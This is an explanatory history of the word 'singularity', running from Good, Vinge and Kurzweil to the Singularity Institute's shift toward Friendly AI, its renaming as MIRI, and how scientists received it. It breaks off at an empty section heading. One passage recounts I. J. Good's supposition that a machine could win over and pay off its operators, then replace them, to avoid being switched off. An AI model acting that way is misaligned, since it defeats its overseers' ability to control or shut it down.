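# Why AI Risk Organizations Dropped or Avoided the Word "Singularity"

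## Three meanings of "singularity" and the institute founded on one of them, to 2005

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the singularity is a hypothetical future event in which technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones and ordinary expectations about the future stop holding. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word this use, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made it famous. In 2000 a small American nonprofit took the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It wanted to bring the singularity about, and within a few years its main worry was whether the event would go well for people. It dropped the word in January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

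Three other organizations often appear alongside the Singularity Institute in discussions of the dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University dates from 2012, when, according to CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer proposed a centre to study "extinction-level" risks from technology. The physicist Max Tegmark and several colleagues founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to steer powerful technologies, especially AI, toward good uses. Of the four organizations, only the Singularity Institute ever had "singularity" in its name.

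### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest idea behind the word "singularity" comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who did not use the word himself. He had been a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park and was a friend of Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could. The better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that quotations of the passage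 often leave out.

Good's argument concerns what happens after someone builds the first machine, and does not predict when that will be. He separately guessed, from how hard he thought the machine would be to build, that it would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. No such machine was built by then, but the argument does not depend on the date.

The argument also doesn't settle whether the explosion would be welcome. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted while he was the Singularity Institute's director, Good had already written in 1959 that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was explaining that people could not rely on switching off the power, because the machine might recommend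 its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the matter. Yet his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, supplied the word and a different emphasis. He was teaching at San Diego State University and wrote the essay for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research center. He argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, and he listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. After that point, existing models of the world would be useless and a new reality would rule. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had met this barrier first,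 because their job was to extrapolate in detail, and their most careful extrapolations now ended, a few decades out, in something they could not describe. He credited the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier use of the word. Von Neumann's colleague Stan Ulam had recalled a conversation from the 1950s about accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

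This is the singularity as a horizon of prediction, but Vinge's short essay combined it with two other ideas that later writers had to separate from it. Vinge quoted Good at length and called the intellectual runaway the essence of the event. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. He then spent several pages looking past his own horizon, at what life among superhuman minds might be like and whether the notion of a separate self could survive there.

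Kurzweil's version, which reached a large public through his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), centres on the growth curves. His thesis, called accelerating change, is that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next, and that the improvement is regular enough to project forward. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of the Singularity Institute's circle, lists the usual evidence: Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. Kurzweil extends such curves and predicts a singularity in 2045.

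### How the senses come apart

The clearest classification of these ideas came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI and co-founder of the Singularity Institute, who complained that people were mashing them together into "Singularity paste". *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives each school a core claim and a bolder strong claim. The core claim of accelerating change is that people expect linear change, while technological change speeds up further change. The strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to predict the dates of future inventions, including human-level AI. For the event horizon, his name for Vinge's school, the core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting a smarter mind's choices requires being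 as smart. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, arguing that anyone who knew where it would move could play chess as well as it did.

The intelligence explosion was his own school and Good's. Its core claim is that intelligence makes technology, which then improves intelligence in a feedback loop. The strong claim is that if each improvement in a mind's intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away, like a nuclear chain reaction above critical mass. With an average of 0.9, one initial improvement leads to about ten in total before the process dies out, while with an average of 1.1, growth continues until it meets some physical limit.

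Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong horizon claim by predicting at all, and the strong explosion claim by assuming that progress will keep its old pace when the researchers are machines.

The Singularity Institute, for example, came to accept Good's argument while doubting the curves. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper the institute published to explain itself, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which would take new insight and not just Moore's law to solve. They did not know when the intelligence explosion would come and could not be confident of human-level AI within the next few decades.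 They also declined to predict whether the explosion would go well or badly, reasoning that if the outcome were already settled, there would be nothing to work on.

The reverse combination is just as coherent. Von Neumann, as Vinge read him, expected ordinary progress to keep accelerating and was not thinking of superhuman minds. A reader could accept every one of Kurzweil's graphs and still reject Good's runaway, for instance because they think the easy improvements to an AI come first and each later one takes more work. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that diminishing returns work against the feedback loop. They argued only that several factors, including a likely surplus of cheap hardware by the time the software exists, favoured a fast rise.

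A person who says they believe in "the Singularity" may be committed to a date, a mechanism, or a limit on what anyone can know. Kurzweil's curves yield dates, while Good's argument gives a sequence of events without dates. Under the strong form of Vinge's horizon, nobody could forecast either happiness or ruin. The optimism that many people hear in the word must come from someone other than Good or Vinge, since both wrote of human extinction as a possible result. In 2007, Yudkowsky noticed that newspaper readers were inventing a fourth meaning, that some nerds believe an unspecified huge thing is about to happen. He called it "apocalyptism" and found it more annoying than the confusion of the other three.

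### An institute to bring it about

The people who founded the institute in 2000 used "Singularity" to name a goal. In March 1999 Yudkowsky had started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible" (*LIST*, the list's own description). On 1 January 2000, at the age of twenty, he released a long strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*. *The Plan to Singularity* defined the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence and proposed to cause it by engineering Good's loop. A "seed AI" would start out less capable than a person, redesign itself to become more intelligent, and use the added intelligence to redesign itself again.

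The plan's deadline was 2010 at the latest and preferably 2005. Yudkowsky chose these dates because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, to become capable of wiping out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman mind in place first. He did not derive the dates from any curve, and he described his timetable as a way of changing the future rather than a projection of its most likely course.

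His plan called for a nonprofit that could hire full-time staff, rent supercomputers and accept tax-deductible gifts, and a nonprofit devoted to what he called Singularity infrastructure would be "a Singularity Institute". He considered the idea of the Singularity extremely powerful and wanted to spread it among internet millionaires, open-source programmers and science-fiction fans. He was much less eager for politicians or television to take it up, and allowed that introductory pages might tone it down so as not to frighten people. But he saw little point in softening the more advanced material, because opponents would accuse the group of plotting the end of humanity whatever it admitted to. The word was chiefly meant to attract allies who already liked the future. Academic scientists were not among the audiences he set out to win.

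Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins, on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent wiki page. Five weeks later the artist and transhumanist Natasha Vita-More asked on a mailing list whether the institute intended to research the oncoming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*, quoted the exchange and added that the futurist John Smart was handling the "other stuff", such as spreading the idea and eventually holding conferences. By 2006 the institute was running its own conference.

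The emphasis on safety grew gradually. The January 2000 plan was for a seed AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and it assumed readers knew why a Singularity was desirable. It presented human extinction as something a superhuman AI would prevent. When the institute obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001, its announcement, carried in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, listed "Friendly AI" among its subjects. This was Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI whose goals are safe and good for people. The announcement promised to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects, but still gave the institute's long-term purpose as to "directly implement" the Singularity. In June, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the problem at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He now wrote that whether a new mind would benefit the world was a separate question from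 how to create one, and that the answer depended on design decisions people would make.

The change happened because Yudkowsky changed his mind about morality. He had supposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to act well on its own, but between 2000 and 2003 he came to see that a superintelligence need not follow human morality at all. In later essays he describes changing his mind slowly and reluctantly. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes himself in 2001 as fighting a rearguard action, finding new justifications for the plan he already had. A reader's comment on another of these essays, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, refers to a "late 2002" realization that building a Friendly AI would be harder and more dangerous than he had thought. The essays are Yudkowsky's recollections of his own errors, written years later, but they are consistent with the dated documents.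 On his website, he also disowned everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as obsolete.

The institute still planned to build an AI after it became concerned with safety. The *Timeline* gives the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

Friendly AI also conflicted with one meaning of the institute's name. If the strong horizon claim were true, and nobody could know anything about what a superhuman mind would do, trying to make one safe would be useless. Yudkowsky and colleagues returned to the example of Deep Blue in 2010 to answer this difficulty. Someone inspecting the program cannot establish that it will defeat Garry Kasparov, but can establish that it searches for winning positions. Similarly, it might be possible to guarantee what an AI is trying to do without foreseeing its moves. They added a thought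 experiment about why such a guarantee could last. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. An AI that started out with good goals would likewise have reason to preserve them each time it rewrote its own code.

To the public, however, the institute explained its name in nearly Vinge's terms. The blog entry *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) quotes a passage in which the institute compared the Singularity to the centre of a black hole. Just as physics breaks down there, the institute said, our model of the future breaks down once that future contains smarter-than-human minds. A reader in 2004 would have concluded that the institute was named after the impossibility of prediction, but its work relied on Good's feedback loop and on the hope of predicting at least what a machine would want.

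*The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, calls the institute's full name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, clunky. It also recalls that the initials led to the wrong website, because siai.org belonged to the Self Insurance Association of Illinois. People shortened the name from the beginning. Yudkowsky's plan used "Singularity Institute" before the organization existed, and the first issue of the institute's *The SIAI Voice*, in May 2004, used both the initials and the short name. Over the following years the short name became the usual one. It left out "for Artificial Intelligence", the only part that showed what the institute studied, so people who didn't know the institute had to guess its subject from "Singularity" alone. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and later that year Kurzweil's book came out.

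## How the word came to suggest inevitable and welcome progress, 2005 to 2012

*The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* (Kurzweil, 2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life becomes irreversibly different. Good had imagined machines surpassing people, but Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, through microscopic devices in the blood and brain, until most human thinking was nonbiological. He included Good's feedback loop as one step in this process and accepted a weak version of Vinge's horizon, writing that it was "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the Singularity. He based his argument mainly on growth curves.

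### The curves and the date

Kurzweil thought most forecasters go wrong by assuming that the future will move at today's pace. He estimated that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every ten years. By that estimate, the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, and the twenty-first would bring about 20,000 years' worth. One of his examples was the Human Genome Project. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and the sceptics among them doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2005) summary of one of his talks, the sceptics still thought they were right in year ten, but the project finished on schedule.

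The mathematics behind the curves is short. *The Singularity Is Near Appendix* starts from two assumptions. The power of computers, V, is proportional to the world's stock of knowledge, W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. Kurzweil's data suggested that computing power had grown even faster than that. It had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributed the shorter doubling times to people investing more in improving computers as computers gave better value.

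An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because its value is finite at every date. The function 1/x has one because its value grows without limit as x approaches zero. Kurzweil knew this and wrote that the change would look like a rupture only to people with unenhanced brains. His date for the singularity therefore depends on a threshold he chose.

Kurzweil set the date of the Singularity at 2045 by comparing computers with brains. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains do about 10²⁶. He predicted that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so one year's new machines would match all living human brains. He did not count this as the Singularity because it was not yet a profound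 expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new machines to exceed all human intelligence a billionfold. He also expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil argued that his forecast did not depend on precise numbers. If he had underestimated the brain's computing power a thousandfold, the Singularity would only come somewhat later. This argument is weaker for software, which he agreed was a separate and more critical problem. He expected researchers to solve it by scanning the brain and working out its methods, with good models by the mid-2020s. The Singularity Institute emphasized software, so it had little reason to share his confidence in the year.

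He also held that historical events had never changed the course of the curves. The Great Depression was "only a minor blip", and after each recession the economy ended up where it would have been anyway. Two world wars, the cold war and other upheavals had not made "the slightest dent" in the pace of technology. He said that stopping it would require repealing capitalism. Others made the same point, including a speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a transcript from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, who said the main source of optimism was that computing seemed to have "absolutely no coupling to the economy".

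The wars and the Depression are poor evidence about whether people could slow technology on purpose. Governments at war paid for computing, including the codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and the Depression was not an attempt to hold computers back. The charts show technology advancing through shocks that had other causes, so we can't infer much from them about what would happen if governments or companies agreed to restrain one particular technology.

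### A conference and a university

In the first chapter of his book, Kurzweil called the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian", but the publisher's description called the process "inexorable" and his view "radically optimistic", and it promised an end to pollution, hunger and poverty and a reversal of ageing. In April 2006 the Los Angeles Times reviewed the book under the headline *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045* and introduced "singularity" as something Kurzweil had discovered. In April 2008 *Expect exponential progress*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, said that faster computing would "unlock a solution to global warming".

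The institute helped spread this version of the word. In 2006 it started the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference, with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first programme, at Stanford, included serious discussion of danger and some dissent. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben on "Being good enough". MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, which lists the talks from all seven years, shows how the programme changed. Leaving aside introductions, panels and a follow-up session, five of the eleven talks in 2006 had "singularity" or its plural in their titles. None did in 2010, and only one did in each of the next two years. By then the topics included a mouse that regenerates tissue, the history of violence, personal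 genomics and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Titles are a rough guide to content, but Kurzweil was on the programme every year, while Yudkowsky was missing in 2008 and 2012.

The institute also advertised the event in Kurzweil's terms. Its press release, *The Singularity Summit* (Singularity Institute, 2009), described a conference on "increasing intelligence and accelerating change", with experts on venture capital and life extension. Kurzweil headed the list of selected speakers, which did not mention Yudkowsky or Friendly AI. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky must have looked like partners to an outsider. Kurzweil also sat on the institute's board for a time. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars*, judging from the board's minutes, thought a miscommunication had kept him from knowing he was a member for most of that time.

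Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008 with backing from Google and NASA, went further. From 2009 it taught students and business leaders at a NASA site in California. According to Singularity University (2012), its mission was to make leaders aware of the "disruptive implications and opportunities of accelerating technologies". AI and robotics was one of eight tracks of study, alongside others such as energy, medicine, networks, entrepreneurship and design. The 2013 post *The Singularity Wars* claimed that this had little to do with the Singularity even as Kurzweil defined it, because he meant a transformation in the 2040s and the university mostly taught "whizzy next-gen technology". Yudkowsky called it "technoyay". A commenter objected that helping people to ride the wave of accelerating change is reasonable under Kurzweil's definition. The poster replied that the university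 dealt only with the present, slow part of the curve. He had also heard graduates say "I was at Singularity last week", using the word as a school's name, as others do with Harvard.

Yudkowsky complained about "Singularity paste" in 2007 and gave the same classification as a talk at that year's Summit, so at least one person worried about AI objected to the confusion well before the institute changed its name. Other complaints come from the very end of the period or after it. In December 2012, Muehlhauser said that the word's meaning "has broadened" in the release announcing that Singularity University was buying the Summit and the institute's brand. *The Singularity Wars* said "Time to stop using the word" after the institute had already done so. Both sources are credible about what had happened to the word, but people who have just given up a name have some incentive to find fault with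 it.

### If it is coming anyway

The word "Singularitarian" changed meaning along with "Singularity". On Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list, it meant someone who wanted to bring the event about. Kurzweil used it for someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which does not require working to bring it about.

The suggestion that the Singularity is inevitable is a problem for people who want to make AI safe. If the Singularity follows from a trend that continued through two world wars and a depression, a decision by a laboratory, a government or a small nonprofit is unlikely to change whether or when it comes. If its character also follows from the trend, no decision changes how it goes, and research into making it go well is a waste of money.

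Warnings about AI, by contrast, are conditional: if someone builds a machine far more intelligent than people without giving it safe goals, the result will probably be a disaster. The warning contains no date, and it could be true even if nobody ever built such a machine. People give it to prevent anyone from building one without safe goals. A listener who takes it for a forecast of doom in 2045 will probably argue about the growth curves or despair, and either way will overlook the question of what goals to give the machine.

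The case for fatalism assumes that the Singularity is both inevitable and welcome, but the curves support only the first assumption. They plot calculations per second per thousand dollars, which can't be used to predict what the machines will try to do. Inevitability doesn't make preparation pointless either. A large earthquake in California is close to inevitable, which is why the state has strict building codes. Someone certain that the Singularity would arrive in 2045 would have more reason to work on safety than someone who thought it might never happen.

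Kurzweil rejected the fatalist conclusion. The philosopher Max More had worried that people who expected the Singularity would lose interest in present-day problems, and Kurzweil wrote that he shared this dislike of "passive Singularitarianism". He wrote that technology could still go wrong, with "profoundly disturbing consequences", and that even small delays would mean more deaths, since heart disease alone kills millions of people a year. His chapter on the dangers has sections on existential risks and on protection from "unfriendly" strong AI. But he thought any significant derailment was unlikely. In his view, human choices affect how much people suffer along the way and how well they defend themselves, but have little effect on whether the Singularity happens.

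Even so, people have continued to read Kurzweil's book as a prophecy. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay from the University of Southern California, presents his law as a claimed proof that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". They have reason to read it this way, since Kurzweil called the Singularity the "destiny of the human-machine civilization" in the prologue and elsewhere wrote of the ultimate destiny of the universe.

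### If it is good news

The optimism also caused a problem for the Singularity Institute, because people tend to assume that an organization favours whatever its name announces. If the public thinks the Singularity means the end of ageing and poverty, the institute sounds confused when it warns that the Singularity might kill everyone.

The texts behind the word are much darker than its reputation, and they do not define the Singularity as necessarily pleasant. Kurzweil reprinted a passage from Vinge about a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and wrote that the Singularity would also strengthen people's ability to act on their "destructive inclinations". In his parable of exponential growth, a lake owner goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than one percent of the water, and comes home to find the lake covered and his fish dead. On the book's jacket, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun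 Microsystems, politely notes that his views on "the balance of promise and peril" differ from Kurzweil's.

Careless readers were only partly responsible for the word's reputation. Kurzweil's quotation from Good stops just before the proviso about a docile machine. Kurzweil was confident because he expected people to merge with machines. He thought future machines would be "human, even if they are not biological", because they would grow out of human civilization, and would have "great respect for their biological heritage". Unenhanced people would see them as devoted servants. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had come to think that a machine's goals depend on how it is designed. If somebody builds a superhuman machine before people have merged with anything, Kurzweil's reason for optimism no longer applies. The two disagreed about AI itself, so the institute could not have settled the matter by explaining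 its preferred definition more clearly. Its founders had also chosen its name out of enthusiasm for the singularity.

### The comparison with religion

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil printed, with permission, a dialogue in which Bill Gates agreed with him "99 percent" and liked the grounding in science, but called his optimism "almost a religious faith". Kurzweil answered that "we need a new religion". He thought the main role of older religions had been to make death seem acceptable, and that people could now do something about it. When Gates suggested a charismatic leader, Kurzweil rejected the idea as part of the old model. Gates asked whether this religion had a God, and Kurzweil said that it did not yet, but that the universe would "wake up" once intelligence had filled it.

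Gates, a friendly critic, also praised the book on its jacket. Kevin Kelly, the founder of *Wired*, wrote that if the claims were true they meant the end of the world as we know it "and the beginning of utopia", and that Kurzweil had nailed them to our front door, as Luther is supposed to have done with his theses. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Accelerating Change* compares the quickening of technology with scriptures that foresee a flood of knowledge, and treats the resemblance as a point in the theory's favour. Yudkowsky, by contrast, complained about "apocalyptism" in 2007, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the word "singularity" had an almost millenarian aura.

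Kurzweil's Singularity resembles a religious prophecy, with a date, a transformation of the body, an escape from death and a name for those who understand. This does not show that he was wrong, because a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still rest on good data, and sceptics still have to answer his charts. But the resemblance affects how people receive the word. Someone who has decided that the Singularity is a faith will treat a warning about AI as part of that faith, without checking that Good's argument does not depend on Kurzweil's dates.

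### Whether an association is reason enough

People associated the word with inevitability and optimism, but none of its three senses implies either. One could conclude that the institute should have kept the name and corrected the public. The Summit was a good place to do so. According to MIRI, it regularly drew more than 800 people, and many who came for Kurzweil would have heard Bostrom or Yudkowsky too. Any replacement would have started with no audience.

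Most people who encounter a name never read its definition, so they take its meaning from its associations. Each new audience needs the same correction, and by 2009 the institute's own press release was reinforcing the misunderstanding. It is also doubtful that the word was attracting the right people. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* recalled that the institute's writing on high technology had not found enough people able to think about the future "in non-crazy ways", and that Yudkowsky turned to teaching good reasoning for that reason. This is weak evidence against the word, since the subject may have been more at fault than the name.

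The word's usefulness depended largely on whom an organization needed to persuade. It had suited the allies the founders wanted in 2000, but when Singularity University announced the purchase in December 2012, Muehlhauser said the institute was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

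## How scientists and donors received the word and the institute, 2007 to 2012

By June 2008 the singularity was famous enough that IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large professional society for engineers, published a special report on it. The introduction, Glenn Zorpette's *Waiting for the Rapture*, described "the creed of the singularitarians". Many of them fervently believed, he wrote, that within a few decades they would be able to upload their consciousness into computers and never face death. He pointed out that people have always yearned to escape death, and repeated the joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks".

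Zorpette's essay, abridged in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), also used the word in two other ways. The singularity would begin soon after engineers built a computer more intelligent than a person, when machines would start producing smarter machines in weeks or days. It would also carry people "beyond the event horizon". The jokes were about living forever, but the essay presented Good's mechanism, Vinge's horizon and the hope of indefinite life as one belief.

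### What the critics attacked

The best-known objections were to Kurzweil's sense of the word. In the same special report, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) attacked the idea of exponential technological growth carried to its logical conclusion. It listed what believers expected from such growth, including superintelligent conscious organisms, tiny robots that cure disease from inside the bloodstream, and direct communication between minds. The verdict under the headline was "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Good's argument does not rely on a growth curve, so a reader could agree with Nordmann entirely and still worry about a machine that designs better machines.

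The magazine also asked a group of scientists and technologists about the singularity. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe one was coming, because being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely. Gordon Moore, whose observation about transistors is the basis for one of Kurzweil's main curves, called himself a sceptic. Not every contributor was hostile. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Jason Kottke highlighted in a blog post of the time, *The singularity*, described capitalism and technology driving each other toward a society so strange that "weird" would be too weak a word for it.

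The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading Kurzweil's book. He objected to Kurzweil's date and to the attitude, sometimes held along with it, that war, poverty, disease and climate change can be left for future machines to solve. He allowed that people might build superintelligent AIs and upload their brains within a century, but thought this less likely than many "in the nerd community" supposed. In 2010, the biologist P. Z. Myers criticized Kurzweil for estimating the complexity of the brain's design from the amount of information in the human genome. Myers argued that the genome codes for proteins and does not contain a design for a brain. A brain grows out of the proteins' interactions with one another and with their surroundings, which nobody can simply read off the sequence.

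The institute also doubted the curves and could have agreed with much of this criticism, but the criticism could still hurt it by association. An engineer who had read the special report and then received a letter from a "Singularity Institute" would reasonably have expected the letter to be about uploading and 2045.

Some critics, however, rejected the institute's own views, an objection that choosing a different word could not have removed. John Horgan, a science journalist who had written for the special report, later introduced the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* by naming Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as smart people who believe things Horgan finds preposterous.

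### The AAAI panel

The scientists whose opinion mattered most to the institute were AI researchers, and a group of them gave a collective view in 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures the year before. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's published list of 25 members includes Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, but nobody from the Singularity Institute.

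The panel's terms of reference mentioned Good's "intelligence explosion" and Vinge's "inevitable march towards an AI 'singularity'", and summarized both as predicting the "unstoppable rise" of powerful computational intelligences. This is unfair to Good, whose argument was about what would happen after somebody built the first ultraintelligent machine. Vinge, as well as Kurzweil, had associated the singularity with inevitability, and that association had spread to the intelligence explosion.

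The members worked by email and telephone for several months in three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of AI, concerns about it and control over it. Milind Tambe's group covered nearer-term disruption, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law. Nineteen people then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. The panel's chairs liked the parallel but did not want anyone to take it too far. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) pointed out that the biologists had faced a sudden new ability and a moratorium on research, whereas AI had progressed smoothly and its own scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

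McAllester's group reviewed the writing on the intelligence explosion and on rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems. Horvitz and Selman reported that its members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The interim report gives little of that explanation beyond the remark about disappointing progress, so it is better evidence of what leading researchers believed than of whether they were right.

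The word "singularity" did some damage here. Horvitz and Selman divided popular expectations into utopian and catastrophic. They gave Kurzweil and his "technological singularity" as the best example of the utopian kind, and cited novels and films about robots for the catastrophic kind. They did not mention the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI, although Yudkowsky had published at length on Friendly AI eight years earlier. They also reported that some panelists saw the study as taking place amid a sense of urgency among non-experts, and gave Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it as the example. A careful, conditional warning about the goals of machines did not clearly fit either category, and they would probably have grouped one from an organization called the Singularity Institute with Kurzweil.

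But the panel also doubted the intelligence explosion, which was the institute's preferred idea and its preferred name for it. Dropping "singularity" in 2009 would have removed one reason for dismissing the institute without resolving the main disagreement. The members seem to have been slightly more open to Good's term. Some wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish several kinds, so that people could judge how likely and how dangerous each was. Horvitz and Selman record no such proposal for the singularity.

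They also record a shared sense that research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable. This is fairly close to the institute's goal of guaranteeing what a machine is trying to do. The researchers could support such work when someone described it in the ordinary language of their field and it did not depend on believing in runaway machines.

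Both chairs later looked back on the panel. In his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the researchers had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He attributed the change of mood five years later to progress in AI, above all in machine perception. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, described McAllester's group as having explored "more speculative long-term outcomes", whereas the 2009 report had referred to the concerns of lay people and science fiction. The researchers had treated the subject as one for outsiders, and the institute would have been an outsider whatever its name, because it had no standing in their journals or conferences.

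### Academics who kept the word

Some academics used the word without apology. The philosopher David Chalmers, well known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the institute's Summit in 2009 and the next year published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He noted that people used the word loosely for any rapid change with unpredictable results, and strictly for a point where speed or intelligence becomes infinite. He took its core meaning to be Good's intelligence explosion and used the word only in that sense.

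Chalmers's argument has three premises. There will be AI at roughly the human level before long, by which he meant within centuries. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than people, and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent people as they are beyond a mouse. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops the process, such as disasters, a lack of inclination to go on, or deliberate prevention. His singularity therefore had no exact date and was not inevitable, and he spent much of the paper on how people might keep it from going badly.

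Chalmers also discussed why academics had ignored the subject. He wrote that one would expect it to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organized by the Singularity Institute. He suggested that the idea's speculative flavour might explain the resistance, which he thought was a shame. He did not blame the word "singularity", which he used in his title.

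The journal devoted a special issue to the subject in 2012. That year the academic publisher Springer also published *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. It included chapters by believers and sceptics, many followed by a short reply from an opponent. The editors reprinted the AAAI panel's findings, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012), although the report doubted that a singularity was coming. The comment printed after it was cheerful. Its writer thought that talk about the Singularity was "only in part about avoiding disaster", that nobody needed to call for help as if no one were listening, and that more and more people would join in, "mostly for happy reasons".

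The institute contributed a chapter by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. The 2012 chapter, written for scholars, used Good's term in its title, although the institute's name and the book's title both used "singularity". Good's term was more useful to the institute because it names a process, which an opponent can dispute step by step, whereas "singularity" had to be defined before the dispute could start.

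So the word did not keep the subject out of academic publishing, at least among philosophers, who are used to working with contested terms and stating which sense they mean. This is weaker evidence of how the word was received by the computer scientists Muehlhauser hoped to hire.

### Doubts about the institute's work

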